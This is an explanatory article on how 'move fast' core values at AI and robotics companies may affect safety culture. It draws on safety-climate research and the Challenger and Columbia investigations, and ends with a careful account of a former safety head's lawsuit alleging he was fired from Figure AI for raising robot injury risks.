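# "Move fast" as a company value in AI and robotics firms, and its effect on safety culture

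## What do "move fast" values say, and what is a safety culture?

Core values are short principles that a company publishes to tell staff, applicants and investors how its people should work. Many companies that build AI models, self-driving cars and robots include speed or boldness among them, usually as "move fast". Critics, including some former employees, blame such values for managers' decisions to proceed despite safety objections. Defenders say that quick releases expose faults sooner, or that competition would make companies move just as fast without the slogan.

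### From "break things" to "stable infra"

Facebook made the phrase "move fast" famous. Mark Zuckerberg started the company in a Harvard dormitory in 2004 and worked to keep the habits of a small group of programmers as it grew. Fortune (2012) reported that posters all over Facebook's campus read "Done is better than perfect" and "Move fast. Break things.", and that managers would scrap even the traditional profile page if someone had a better idea.

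In February of that year, Zuckerberg explained the thinking to future shareholders in a letter that accompanied the company's stock-market filing. He wrote in *Letter From Mark Zuckerberg, Continued* that most companies slow down too much as they grow because they fear making mistakes more than they fear losing opportunities. Applied to products, his argument is that growing companies worry too much about releasing something faulty and not enough about releasing something good too late. He listed "Move Fast" second among five core values and quoted "Move fast and break things" as a company saying. Snopes, in *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, 'Move Fast And Break Things'?*, confirmed the attribution, along with the line that followed, "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough".

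Zuckerberg dropped "break things" from the slogan on 30 April 2014, at F8, Facebook's conference for outside developers. A new sign read "Move fast with stable infra", short for infrastructure, and the audience laughed, according to AP. He said that fixing bugs "was slowing us down". BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is Over* described the new stress on stability as an effort to attract developers. The same day, *f8* (Sukhar, 2014), a post on the company's blog, announced a two-year stability guarantee for core products. The best-known retreat from "break things" was therefore a decision about software reliability, which Zuckerberg defended as a way to make the company faster.

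Facebook kept "move fast" as a value. In July 2018, its careers page, *Do the most meaningful work of your career*, still listed it beside "Be bold". In October 2021, Facebook told applicants that it was better to "move fast and make mistakes than to move slowly and miss opportunities", which is almost the same argument as in 2012. In February 2022, after renaming the company Meta, Zuckerberg issued six new values. "Move Fast" came first, and Fortune (2022) noted that "Be Bold" was gone.

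### The wording in 2026

The table below compares Meta's current text with that of four other companies. The wording for Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic comes from their own sites: Meta's culture page as of August 2026, Amazon's leadership principles as of November, OpenAI's *Core values* as of June, and Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* as of November. The Tesla entry is weaker evidence because it comes from a second-hand list in *Tesla's Organizational Culture & Its Characteristics*, an article on the business-analysis site Panmore. Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, also counts moving fast among its values.

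| Company | Speed or boldness | Wording that pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | "We build and learn faster than anyone else" | A separate principle on keeping people safe and preventing harm |
| Tesla (second-hand) | "Move Fast"; "Do the Impossible" | None among the six titles |
| Amazon | "Bias for Action": "Speed matters in business" | "Insist on the Highest Standards": defects must not go "down the line" |
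| OpenAI | "Intense and scrappy", which includes "urgency" | "AGI focus": a commitment to "safe, beneficial AGI" |
| Anthropic | "very bold" action; a shared mission lets staff "act swiftly together" | "safety-first company"; a "race to the top" on safety |

Meta also promises that its people will speed up their most important projects "by methodically removing barriers that get in the way". It does not distinguish barriers that waste time from those that take time on purpose, such as safety reviews. Its principle about preventing harm is in another list further down the page, and Meta does not say which of the two takes priority.

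Amazon, whose businesses include warehouse robots and the robotaxi company Zoox, justifies its preference for speed by saying that many decisions are reversible and "do not need extensive study". This implies that irreversible decisions might need it. Under another of its sixteen principles, "Have Backbone; Disagree and Commit", leaders must challenge decisions they disagree with, even when doing so is exhausting, but "Once a decision is determined, they commit wholly." A safety engineer at Amazon is therefore obliged to object to a decision they think is unsafe, but must stop objecting once it is made.

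OpenAI has rewritten its list more thoroughly than the others. In October 2022 its values included "Audacious" and "Thoughtful", which it said meant that it would "thoroughly consider the consequences of our work". Both were gone a year later. Semafor's *OpenAI has quietly changed its 'core values'* compared the careers page with a screenshot from 25 September 2023 and found that five new values had replaced all six old ones. The first was "AGI focus", and OpenAI added that anything that didn't serve this aim was "out of scope". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has likened to a median human you could hire as a co-worker.

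It is unclear which list of OpenAI's values is in force. The 2023 values were still on the company's site in June 2026, but Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Careers Page*, a third party's copy from March 2026, has a different set. It includes "Ship joy" and "Creativity over control", which prefers creative solutions "even if sometimes imperfect". It also includes "Act with humility", which OpenAI connects to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a product in successive versions and correcting it based on what is learned from its use. In April, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) committed the company to "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and to relaxing constraints as evidence comes in. OpenAI's 2026 texts could therefore be used to support either moving fast or waiting.

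Anthropic is the only one of the five to call itself a safety company in its values, but those values do not favour caution in every conflict. The company makes its mission, rather than safety itself, "the final arbiter in our decisions", and the mission is to help the world through the arrival of powerful AI. An employee who believed that delay would put less careful rivals ahead could cite that value as a reason to hurry.

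### What a company declares and what it enacts

All of these texts are declared values, meaning principles that a company publishes as its own. Enacted values are what the company actually rewards, tolerates and punishes. For example, if a robot maker prints "safety first" on its badges but promotes only the people who ship on time, its enacted value is speed.

The distinction goes back to Edgar Schein, a social psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985) describes culture at three levels. Artefacts are the surface level, which a visitor can see and hear, such as posters, office layouts and the way people address the boss. Espoused values are the middle level, the values members profess when asked why they work as they do. Basic assumptions are the deepest level, beliefs that have worked for so long that members no longer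 notice or debate them. Where an espoused value and an assumption differ, Schein expected people to act on the assumption.

Declared values correspond to the middle level. Enacted values correspond less neatly to the lowest level, which consists of assumptions that an outsider can only infer. Companies enact values through decisions such as promotions, dismissals and postponed launches, which leave a record that an investigator or a court can examine.

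Declared and enacted values sometimes agree. MIT Sloan Management Review compared the agility and innovation that Tesla claimed on its website with the views of 2,810 employees. Tesla ranked in the 98th percentile of a large sample of firms on agility, 1.9 standard deviations above its industry's average, and did even better on innovation. The comparison shows that employees recognised the speed Tesla advertised, but it did not measure how that speed affected safety. A leaked handbook for new employees offers weaker evidence of the same agreement. Business Insider quoted its claim that Tesla does "what others tell us is impossible", and Tesla did not comment.

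Companies also use their declared values to choose people, so the words have at least one practical effect. Amazon trains some employees as "bar raisers", interviewers from outside the hiring team who judge candidates against the leadership principles. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates* that OpenAI began testing something similar in October 2026. An interviewer from another team asks how the applicant would contribute to the mission and weigh trade-offs. OpenAI told Forlini that there is no right answer and that it welcomes disagreement. The pilot started with marketing and human resources, so it offers no evidence yet about the engineers who build the models.

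### Safety culture and safety climate

The term safety culture comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in 1986 in its review of the Chernobyl accident. The group's 1991 report, INSAG-4, defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at nuclear plants "receive the attention warranted by their significance". More generally, a safety culture is the set of shared habits and beliefs that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with other aims.

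The group spelled out "overriding" by calling for every operator to publish a safety policy stating clearly that safety would, if necessary, override production demands and project schedules. It also said individuals should question what they see, stop and think when a problem arises, proceed with deliberate care and avoid shortcuts. INSAG-4 relies on declared values too, but it ranks them. It also places demands on managers and each worker because a policy statement alone would not be enough.

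A speed value can conflict with this definition only when a safety question takes time to answer and the company could not repair the possible harm with a later update. Suppose that a team plans to release a robot on Friday, and on Wednesday a test gives a result that nobody can explain. Finding the cause would take three weeks. The delay is certain and visible to everyone, while the harm may never happen. Under INSAG-4, the team must first ask how serious the unexplained result could be, and postpone the release if it could be very serious. Facebook's 2021 wording points the team the other way, because the company has already said that it prefers making mistakes to moving too slowly. Zuckerberg was writing about a website, where the broken thing was usually a feature, but a robot arm or a car can injure or kill someone.

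The group's definition of safety culture calls for attention in proportion to significance, so a minor fault can receive minor attention, but a company cannot class a fault as minor just to meet its schedule. A standard written for reactors may still be somewhat too strict for a chatbot or a delivery robot.

Habits and beliefs are difficult to measure directly, so researchers often survey employees about safety climate instead, meaning their shared perception of how much priority safety really has. Dov Zohar, an Israeli psychologist, introduced the measure in a 1980 study of factories. The questionnaires ask, for example, whether managers act on safety suggestions and how they behave when production falls behind. The answers reflect enacted values as workers see them.

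Safety staff are people whose job is to find, assess or limit the harm a product can do. A decision-maker overrules them by going ahead despite knowing they object, or by removing their power to object, for instance by ending their right to review a launch. An executive who never heard the objection has not overruled anyone, though this may mean that bad news does not reach executives at the company. Overruling safety staff does not always indicate a poor safety culture, because they can be wrong, and a company that never overruled them would be letting them make all its decisions.

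### Five grades of evidence

Most accounts of safety staff being overruled come from people with something at stake, and some accounts have been tested much more thoroughly than others. They fall into five grades, from strongest to weakest.

- An official finding is a conclusion that a regulator, court or accident investigator has reached after an inquiry, usually with power to demand documents. Its authority extends only to the question the body examined. An investigator may establish that a company lacked a safety plan without establishing why.
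- In a company admission, the firm itself concedes a fact that damages it. Companies rarely do this without cause, but their lawyers choose the words. A settlement in which the company admits no wrongdoing does not count.
- Sworn testimony exposes the witness to prosecution for a deliberate lie. It remains one person's recollection, and it gains a good deal when the other side has cross-examined the witness.
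- An allegation in a lawsuit is one party's account of what it hopes to prove. American courts let a case begin on claims that are plausible, before anyone has tested them, and a dismissed employee who sues has money and reputation riding on the result.
- An anonymous report reaches the public through a journalist who knows the source's identity when readers do not. Several independent sources, or an internal document that the company does not dispute, make it more credible.

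A single case can contain several grades of evidence. For example, a company may admit that it dismissed an engineer but deny the reason he alleges. Published values fall outside this ranking. A company's own page is excellent evidence of the values it declares, but it does not show by itself whether the company acts on them.

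## How could a written value lead to safety staff being overruled?

If a written value affects launch decisions, it does so through the people who make them. It may change who gets that job, what they expect their superiors to reward, or how much evidence they need before they agree to delay a launch. Researchers studied most of these effects in factories, hospitals and the American space programme, so their theories apply to AI and robotics companies only by analogy. Each effect should, however, leave traces that an outsider could look for.

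### Whom the company hires, promotes and dismisses

A written value has its most direct effect through personnel decisions. Amazon screens candidates against its principles, and Figure AI has said that it hires and fires by its values. Suppose that a robot maker asks every applicant to describe a time when they delivered something faster than anyone expected. The interviewer learns little about whether the applicant has ever stopped a project, and an applicant who has stopped several may have fewer examples of fast delivery to give. After some years, most of the managers who decide on launches will be people who were promoted for launching products. They could overrule safety staff without being reckless or even remembering the slogan.

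Existing employees also learn from promotions and dismissals. In slides for a talk, Dov Zohar (2016), who introduced the measurement of safety climate, gave an example of a question employees ask themselves: did the company reward Joe, who broke some safety rules to meet a deadline? Zohar argued from expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, that taking the shortcut is rational unless safe work brings more money or approval than the alternatives. Most shortcuts end well, so employees who take them are often rewarded and seldom penalized.

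Promotion and dismissal records would show whether this is happening. If it is, people who skipped checks and shipped on time would be promoted faster than people who delayed a launch for a reason that proved sound. Safety staff who objected would also lose their jobs more often than colleagues with similar performance reviews who kept quiet. The comparison is necessary because an engineer who objected may have lost the job because of poor work or a general round of cuts.

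### Which aim wins

Nearly every company wants both speed and safety, so employees need to know which takes priority when the two conflict. Zohar's theory of safety climate is about this ranking. According to Zohar (2014), employees use the perceived priority of one demand over another, such as speed over accuracy, to judge which behaviour is likely to be rewarded. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Production often takes priority over safety*, he said that even where a company displays a safety statement, managers talk to workers about output and judge them by it.

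Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, explained how employees work out how their company ranks its priorities. Employees face many policies, some of which contradict each other, and no single decision reveals much, so they look for a pattern. If managers repeatedly ignore safety issues, or make them "contingent on production pressures", workers conclude that speed is rewarded more than care, as long as the pattern is clear and stable.

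The theory distinguishes top managers, who set policies, from supervisors, who turn those policies into daily instructions. Supervisors should have more influence on behaviour because they praise, criticise and assign work every day, while pay reviews happen once a year and their results are uncertain. A test engineer at a robot company would learn less from the values page than from how the team leader reacts to a failed test two days before a demonstration.

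A manager who has learned that speed ranks first can overrule safety staff without being hostile to safety. The manager weighs their objection against the deadline like any other drawback, and already knows that more senior people would favor the deadline.

Evidence of whether a company puts speed ahead of safety comes from days when the two conflict, because on other days it can pursue both. Zohar and Luria's questionnaire includes items on work that falls behind, on whether top managers consider safety when setting the schedule, and on whether they give safety staff the power they need. An outsider with access to launch records could also count how often safety staff asked for more time and how often the launch date then moved. If it moved in none of twenty cases, the company would find it hard to maintain that safety comes first, though two cases would be too few to show much.

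### Who has to prove what

Safety evidence is often inconclusive when a launch decision has to be made. That doubt delays the launch if the product team must show that the product is safe, but lets it go ahead if safety staff must show that it is dangerous. A written commitment to speed favours the second arrangement because it means that delays have to be justified.

The best-documented example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of its booster rockets, had failed. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, were worried about the cold. The company advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, had asked that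 the choice to launch be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". Thiokol's managers then reversed the company's advice, although its engineers still opposed the launch.

The official findings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident show two different failures. Thiokol's managers knew of their engineers' objection and overruled it. NASA's most senior launch officials did not overrule anyone, because nobody had told them of the original advice or the continuing opposition. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

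The engineers lost the argument partly because they had to prove that a cold launch was unsafe. They had too little data to persuade NASA's managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. When the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked the booster project's chief engineer in 1992 why NASA had not redesigned the joint earlier, he described the same standard. He said that redesign costs money and time, so you had to "show you've got a technical issue that is unsafe to fly" (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*).

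Chemical Processing's *Challenger Disaster 40 Years Later* draws the lesson that companies should demand positive proof of safety before they proceed. Nobody can prove that a robot is safe in every kitchen, so that rule would stop every launch if taken literally. A workable version is to set a threshold in advance, such as a number of trials without a failure, and delay the launch until the team reaches it.

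The burden of proof is easy to see in a company's paperwork. An empty safety field on a launch form may count as a reason to wait or as consent to launch. Meeting minutes may show managers asking objectors for data that no test has yet produced, while nobody asks the product team for evidence.

### Fixed dates and shorter tests

Testing tends to come last in a project, so when design work overruns and the launch date doesn't move, there is less time for testing. Companies that prize speed are more likely to announce ambitious launch dates and to treat missing one as a failure of character.

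Shortening a test makes it more likely to miss a rare fault. In a hypothetical example, a robot arm has a fault that appears at random in 1 of every 500 trials. The team plans 1,500 trials, which gives it a probability of 1 − (499/500)^1500, or about 95%, of seeing the fault at least once. Then the design runs late, the deadline stays fixed, and the team has time for only 300 trials. The probability falls to 1 − (499/500)^300, or about 45%. The team will now probably miss the fault, and it would then have 300 trials without a failure to show the managers.

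Three hundred trials without a fault are weak evidence of safety, because even a fault that appeared in 1 of 100 trials would escape them about 5% of the time. But a safety engineer who suspects a problem has no recorded failure to cite, and will lose the argument if the company requires proof of danger. Customers would soon find a fault that occurred once in 500 movements, because a hundred robot arms that each repeated the movement 500 times a day would produce it about 100 times daily.

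NASA's shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA's leaders had committed to launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, in February 2004. They dismissed suggestions that the date would be hard to meet, although an outside task force had warned in 2002 of "significant risk" to the schedule. Columbia's mission did not go to the station, but any delay to it would have delayed the flights that did. The board concluded that the goal of finishing Node 2 on time encouraged managers to keep flying.

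Schedule pressure continued at NASA after the Columbia accident. In 2005, Discovery made the first shuttle flight since Columbia and shed a slab of foam about a metre long. Lower-level engineers had earlier flagged the part it came from for removal, modification or extra inspection. Space.com's *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* reports that two independent review teams concluded that schedule pressure had influenced how many safety changes NASA attempted before the flight. Discovery returned safely, so this was a near miss, an event that could have hurt someone but by luck did not.

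An investigator could detect this route by comparing the number of trials a team planned with the number it ran, and by checking whether the team changed the plan or the date when work fell behind. Interviews with staff at different levels can also help, because managers may not notice the pressure they exert and are then unlikely to reduce it. Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, quoted the board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure while every worker reported a lot of it.

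Shortening a test can still be the right decision, because delay costs money. In a second invented example, a two-week delay for extra tests would cost a company $6 million. Its product has a 2% chance of having a serious fault, and the tests would catch half of such faults. Waiting would therefore lower the chance of launching with a serious fault from 2% to 1%.

Suppose the company counts only its own losses from such a fault, such as recalls, lawsuits and lost sales, and puts them at $200 million. Waiting saves 1% of that, or $2 million on average, which is less than the $6 million that waiting costs, so the company ships. Now suppose it also counts harm to outsiders for which it would never have to pay, which raises the total to $1 billion. Waiting then saves $10 million on average, so the company should wait. The decision changes when the harm counted passes $600 million. A finance manager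 and a safety engineer could agree on every probability, do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about the launch because they count different people's losses.

A speed value could also affect the estimates. If the harm stays at $1 billion but a manager who fears missed opportunities puts the cost of delay at $12 million, the company now ships. It also ships if the delay costs $6 million but someone optimistic lowers the chance of a serious fault from 2% to 1%, since waiting then saves only $5 million. Nobody can check a guess like that when the decision is made. A launch memo that itemises the cost of delay but gives no figure for harm to outsiders would be a sign that the company is leaving that harm out of its decision.

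### Learning to stay silent

Managers can overrule only the objections people raise. Amy Edmondson of Harvard, who studied why people keep quiet, defined team psychological safety in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) as a shared belief "that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members of such a team trust that the others will not embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. The term concerns social risk, so a team can have high psychological safety and still build a dangerous machine.

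Edmondson argued that people who admit an error or ask for help may look incompetent to those watching, who often influence their promotions, raises and assignments. Speaking up mostly benefits the team, but the speaker takes the risk. She quoted nurses from two hospital teams. One explained that drug mistakes were so serious that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". The other said, "You get put on trial!" Both worked for the same hospital, so nothing it declared about openness can explain the difference. In a later study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Edmondson found that teams with more psychological safety also did more to learn, for example by seeking feedback and discussing errors. This correlation does not show which came first.

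Edmondson also pointed out that this kind of learning takes time and may produce nothing. Wasted time is more conspicuous at a company that prizes speed. Someone there who reports an odd test result, which may turn out to be caused by a loose cable, risks looking obstructive as well as incompetent. Rank also makes it harder to object. In the transcript that Vaughan quotes, one engineer told the Challenger investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure or anything." Amazon's "disagree and commit" rule could discourage an objection based on evidence that arrives soon after a decision.

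It is hard to tell from a company's records whether safety staff are keeping concerns to themselves. If they never object, they are never overruled, and a low count of reported near misses may mean either that work is careful or that workers are afraid to report. Comparing teams that do similar work helps to tell which. If one team reports ten times as many errors as another, the team with fewer reports deserves a closer look. Objections that first appear in exit interviews, anonymous surveys or testimony after an accident are a stronger sign that staff kept quiet, though hindsight can make people remember a slight doubt as a serious one.

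### How exceptions accumulate

Vaughan began her research on Challenger expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken rules to stay on schedule. But transcripts of 160 official interviews and more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents led her to conclude that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct".

O-rings had come back damaged from shuttle flights for years. Engineers at first treated the damage as a sign of danger. They analysed it and decided that the risk was acceptable, and the next flight returned safely. Their decision served as a precedent when damage recurred, and they accepted more and more of it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the process by which repeated departures from a safety rule, each without visible harm, come to seem acceptable.

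She gave three causes, which had to act together. The repeated decisions built a shared belief that flying was safe. Budget cuts and schedules led both engineers and managers to treat compromises between cost, time and safety as an ordinary part of engineering. Everyone knew of the damage, but the structure of the organisation hid how serious the problem was. Reviews before a flight began with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, which were reduced to two pages and ten minutes by the time the matter reached the top.

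In 1985 NASA placed a launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters because of O-ring damage, and the project manager waived it before six flights in a row. Members of the presidential commission saw this as contempt for the rule. Vaughan found that a waiver at NASA was a document signed after an extra review, so the manager had followed the rule each time. If she is right, an auditor checking for violations would have found none.

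Vaughan argues that the habits of earlier years also produced the decision, made the night before, to launch Challenger. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had opposed the launch most vigorously, read her manuscript and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because her theory is more convincing about the years when engineers and managers agreed than about that night, when they disagreed and particular managers chose to proceed.

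Columbia's history follows the same pattern. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's design required that the shuttle's external fuel tank shed no debris. Yet debris damaged Columbia on its first flight in 1981, and workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Managers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance job between flights rather than a danger during them.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a more general account of such drift in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured people at work as moving within a space of possible ways to do a job, bounded by economic failure, an unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which accidents happen. Managers push people away from economic failure by demanding efficiency, and people move away from an unacceptable workload by looking for easier ways to work. Both pressures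 drive them towards the limit of acceptable performance.

They may not notice how close they are, because well-designed systems have several layers of protection and breaching one has no visible effect. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Several people in different departments had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

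Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns could push against the pressure for efficiency, but only while the company kept them up. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. He did not discuss speed slogans, but in his scheme "move fast" would add to the pressure for efficiency, and a declared safety value would be one more campaign. The pressure can exist without a slogan. NASA accumulated exceptions for the O-rings between 1977 and 1986, before it adopted "faster, better, cheaper" as its motto in the 1990s.

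At an AI or robotics company, the evidence would be in the log of exceptions. The company would grant the same waiver repeatedly, perhaps allowing a larger deviation each time, on the grounds that nothing had gone wrong before. Staff might also move a problem from the safety list to the maintenance list without a new test showing it was harmless.

### Is "move fast" too vague to decide anything?

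The main objection to all these routes is that such values are too vague to settle a decision, and so can't explain why it was made. A manager who cuts a robot arm's test plan from 1,500 trials to 300 can quote "move fast", and so can one who hires more testers to finish all 1,500 on time. Most companies also publish a statement about quality or harm, so each side in a dispute can quote one that supports its position.

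Employees learn what a vague rule means from what the company rewards. Rasmussen noted that senior managers state their aims in general terms, and people at each level below must interpret them because there are several ways to carry them out. Zohar and Luria likewise argued that supervisors have discretion because written procedures never cover every situation, and that employees learn the real priorities from how supervisors use it. If the engineer who completed 1,500 trials lost a bonus for lateness, and the one who stopped at 300 got a promotion, their colleagues will take "move fast" to mean finishing sooner with fewer trials.

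This answers the charge of vagueness, but a company with the same rewards and no slogan might make the same decisions. The words could still matter in two ways. New employees read them before they have seen anyone promoted, and may interpret the first ambiguous events accordingly. In a meeting, a manager who wants to launch can also quote a company principle, while the objector needs data. Both suggestions are conjectures, which a company could test by changing the words but not the rewards and seeing whether decisions changed.

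Supervisors sometimes use their discretion to favour safety over speed. Zohar and Luria found that, of the work groups whose safety climate differed markedly from their company's, 84.2% had a better one. They inferred that top managers tolerate supervisors who are stricter about safety than company policy more readily than those who are laxer, though possibly only while the strictness does little to slow production or cause missed schedules.

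## What happened at Figure AI?

Figure AI, a company in San Jose, California, that builds humanoid robots, lists "Move Fast & Be Technically Fearless" as the first of its values. In November 2025, its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company. He alleges that Figure dismissed him because he had warned executives that its robots could seriously injure people, and he says his safety work clashed with the company's values. Figure denies his account. The company publishes its values on its website, but almost everything known about events inside Figure comes from the allegations in Gruendel's complaint.

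### A "safe, high quality product"

Figure explains its first value with the sentence "Hesitation is the enemy of momentum", and promises "calculated risks to embrace the unknown without fear of failure". Another value is "Aggressively Optimistic". In a longer culture document, Figure tells employees and applicants that it will "hire, recognize, reward, and fire based on these cultural values." If Figure keeps that promise, its values should affect careers more directly than values a company only declares.

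Both texts also mention safety. Under "Product First, Mission Focused", Figure asks its staff to avoid distraction and stay "laser-focused on shipping a safe, high quality product". Gruendel's lawyers left that out of the passage quoted in Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a post on a personal blog. They wrote that his commitment to safety clashed with the values "Move Fast & Be Technically Fearless", "aggressive optimism" and "bring a commercially viable humanoid to market". The last phrase also comes from "Product First, Mission Focused", two sentences before the word "safe". Plaintiffs don't have to quote text that helps the defendant, but someone who read only that passage would think Figure's values ignored safety.

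The word may not have been in the company's values when Gruendel worked there. The current values page describes Figure 03, a robot the company introduced in October 2025, so it dates from after his dismissal. The culture document has nearly the same sentence but no date.

The word "safe" would give a safety engineer limited help in any case. Figure does not say whether safety or speed comes first when making the product safe would delay it, whereas the nuclear industry's definition of safety culture makes safety an overriding priority. The first value is also harder on the engineer than on the product team, because asking for three more weeks of tests is a form of hesitation, which Figure has called an enemy. The culture document also warns that if the company becomes bureaucratic, "morale will die and so will the business". Safety engineers work through written requirements, risk assessments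 and signatures, which a manager worried by that warning could easily mistake for bureaucracy.

### Gruendel's account

When Figure offered Gruendel a job in August 2024, he had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety and had worked at Amazon. According to the complaint, as reported by Kalil, executives told Gruendel at the time that safety was a top priority. He officially started on 7 October.

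Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* gives the fullest press account of what Gruendel alleges happened next. He says that in his first week he found Figure had no formal safety procedures for its robots, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risks. He also says the only other person responsible for workers' safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing.

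Figure's leaders were receptive at first. Brett Adcock, the founder and chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, approved a safety roadmap. They also told Gruendel that they disliked written product requirements, and he replied that this was abnormal in machinery safety and worried him. Written requirements matter because they can set limits to test against, such as the greatest force an arm may exert when a person is within reach. Without a limit written down before a test, engineers cannot show afterwards that the robot failed, and they have no agreed standard for deciding whether to proceed.

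Gruendel also alleges that the vice president for commercial matters told him the company would not follow his safety mandates because Adcock "would shoot us if we did it". If managers could ignore his mandates, he lacked stop-release authority, the power to block a launch on safety grounds without a product manager's consent.

At the start of 2025, Adcock asked what it would take to put Figure's robots in people's homes. Gruendel wrote a second roadmap, published it internally and held a meeting about it, which Adcock skipped. He then sent Adcock a shorter version and got no answer. Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, reports a further allegation that Adcock withdrew from their safety meetings, which went from weekly to fortnightly, monthly and then quarterly.

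In public, Figure looked much more committed to safety. In early 2025 Gruendel announced on LinkedIn that the company was setting up a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety. According to heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*, the centre would test whether the robots stayed stable while standing and moving, recognised people and animals, and could move out of the way to avoid injuring someone. Figure also promised quarterly progress reports, including a list of failures. If that list covered near misses, outsiders could use it to check part of what Gruendel now alleges. Robotics 24/7's *Figure AI intends to ship 100,000 humanoids by 2029* covered both the sales target and, under the heading "Safety first", the new centre.

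Gruendel also presented a safety plan to investors, who liked it. According to Landymore's summary of the complaint, Edelberg then gutted the "unchangeable" plan, although it had helped persuade them to invest. Gruendel warned Figure's leaders that the cut "could be interpreted as fraudulent". Kalil describes the warning as an accusation that executives defrauded investors, but Gruendel is suing over retaliation and wrongful termination, not fraud.

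The timing of the cut is unclear. Kalil places it after the funding round closed, while Landymore places it before the impact tests of July 2025. Figure announced the round, which raised more than $1 billion and valued the company at $39 billion, on 16 September. Companies often announce a round some time after investors have committed their money, so both accounts could be right. The dates matter because cutting a plan while investors are still considering it is different from revising it months later for engineering reasons.

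In the July tests, Gruendel measured how hard the company's F.02 robot could hit. He alleges that it moved at "super-human speed" and struck with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The next day, in a review that Kalil dates to 29 July, a vice president praised his "continued growth and impact" and told him he was getting a raise of $10,000 a year.

Gruendel then wrote to Adcock on Slack that the robot could cause "severe permanent injury on humans". Adcock did not reply, and Gruendel told Edelberg that Figure had to move its staff away from the robots immediately. Gruendel had also created an anonymous survey for reporting injuries, near misses and other safety problems, but some employees came to him directly instead. That would be a mixed sign in light of Edmondson's research on speaking up, since they trusted Gruendel but perhaps not the company's channels.

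The complaint describes a near miss in which a robot malfunctioned beside an employee and punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the stainless-steel door. Kalil also mentions an incident in which a robot came within two feet (60 cm) of kicking someone in the head.

Gruendel also pressed for an emergency stop, a control that halts a machine at once, to protect employees who worked near the robots. Gizmodo reports his claim that the company cooperated at first and then more or less abandoned the project. Kalil makes the narrower claim that Figure dropped the certification of the emergency stop, which would have shown that the control worked reliably. People could reasonably disagree about the right design, because stopping a humanoid is harder than stopping a robot arm bolted to the floor. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the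 person the stop was meant to protect. Gruendel says he discovered in August that Edelberg had also removed a safety feature from F.02 because he "did not like the aesthetic appearance" of it, a decision that is harder to explain on engineering grounds.

Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. According to Gizmodo, the executive who dismissed him had also announced his raise. Kalil reports that the executive cited a "change in business direction".

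If all of this is true, Figure's managers overruled Gruendel several times. Edelberg knew of Gruendel's objections when he cut the roadmap, and Gruendel's dismissal left him unable to object at all. The unanswered Slack message is weaker evidence of this, because Adcock may not have read it.

### Figure's answer

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance", called his allegations "falsehoods" and said that Figure would disprove them in court. The statement rejects his account as a whole but does not address individual events such as the refrigerator or the roadmap.

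Some public evidence supports Figure. The company hired Gruendel, an experienced safety engineer, and by his own account it approved his first roadmap and gave him a raise. On 30 June 2025, about a month before the impact tests, he wrote on LinkedIn that "Our safety-forward approach to product development consistently prioritizes the highest risks". The post, which Kalil found, seems hard to reconcile with his complaint. But it was about the robot's battery, and employees seldom criticise their employer in a product announcement.

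The July review is more awkward for Figure, which has to explain how an employee whose "impact" it praised on 29 July was performing badly enough to be fired 35 days later. It could argue that the review was too generous or that his work got worse in August. It also has to reconcile "poor performance" with the "change in business direction" that Gruendel says he was given as the reason at the time. Both reasons could be true, for instance if Figure wanted a different kind of safety work and thought him unsuited to it, but a changed explanation usually helps a dismissed employee.

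Gruendel filed the complaint on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported. Figure had not filed a response when Kalil wrote about the case. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), a December 2026 profile of Adcock, still covered the lawsuit. There is no known verdict, settlement or ruling on the facts.

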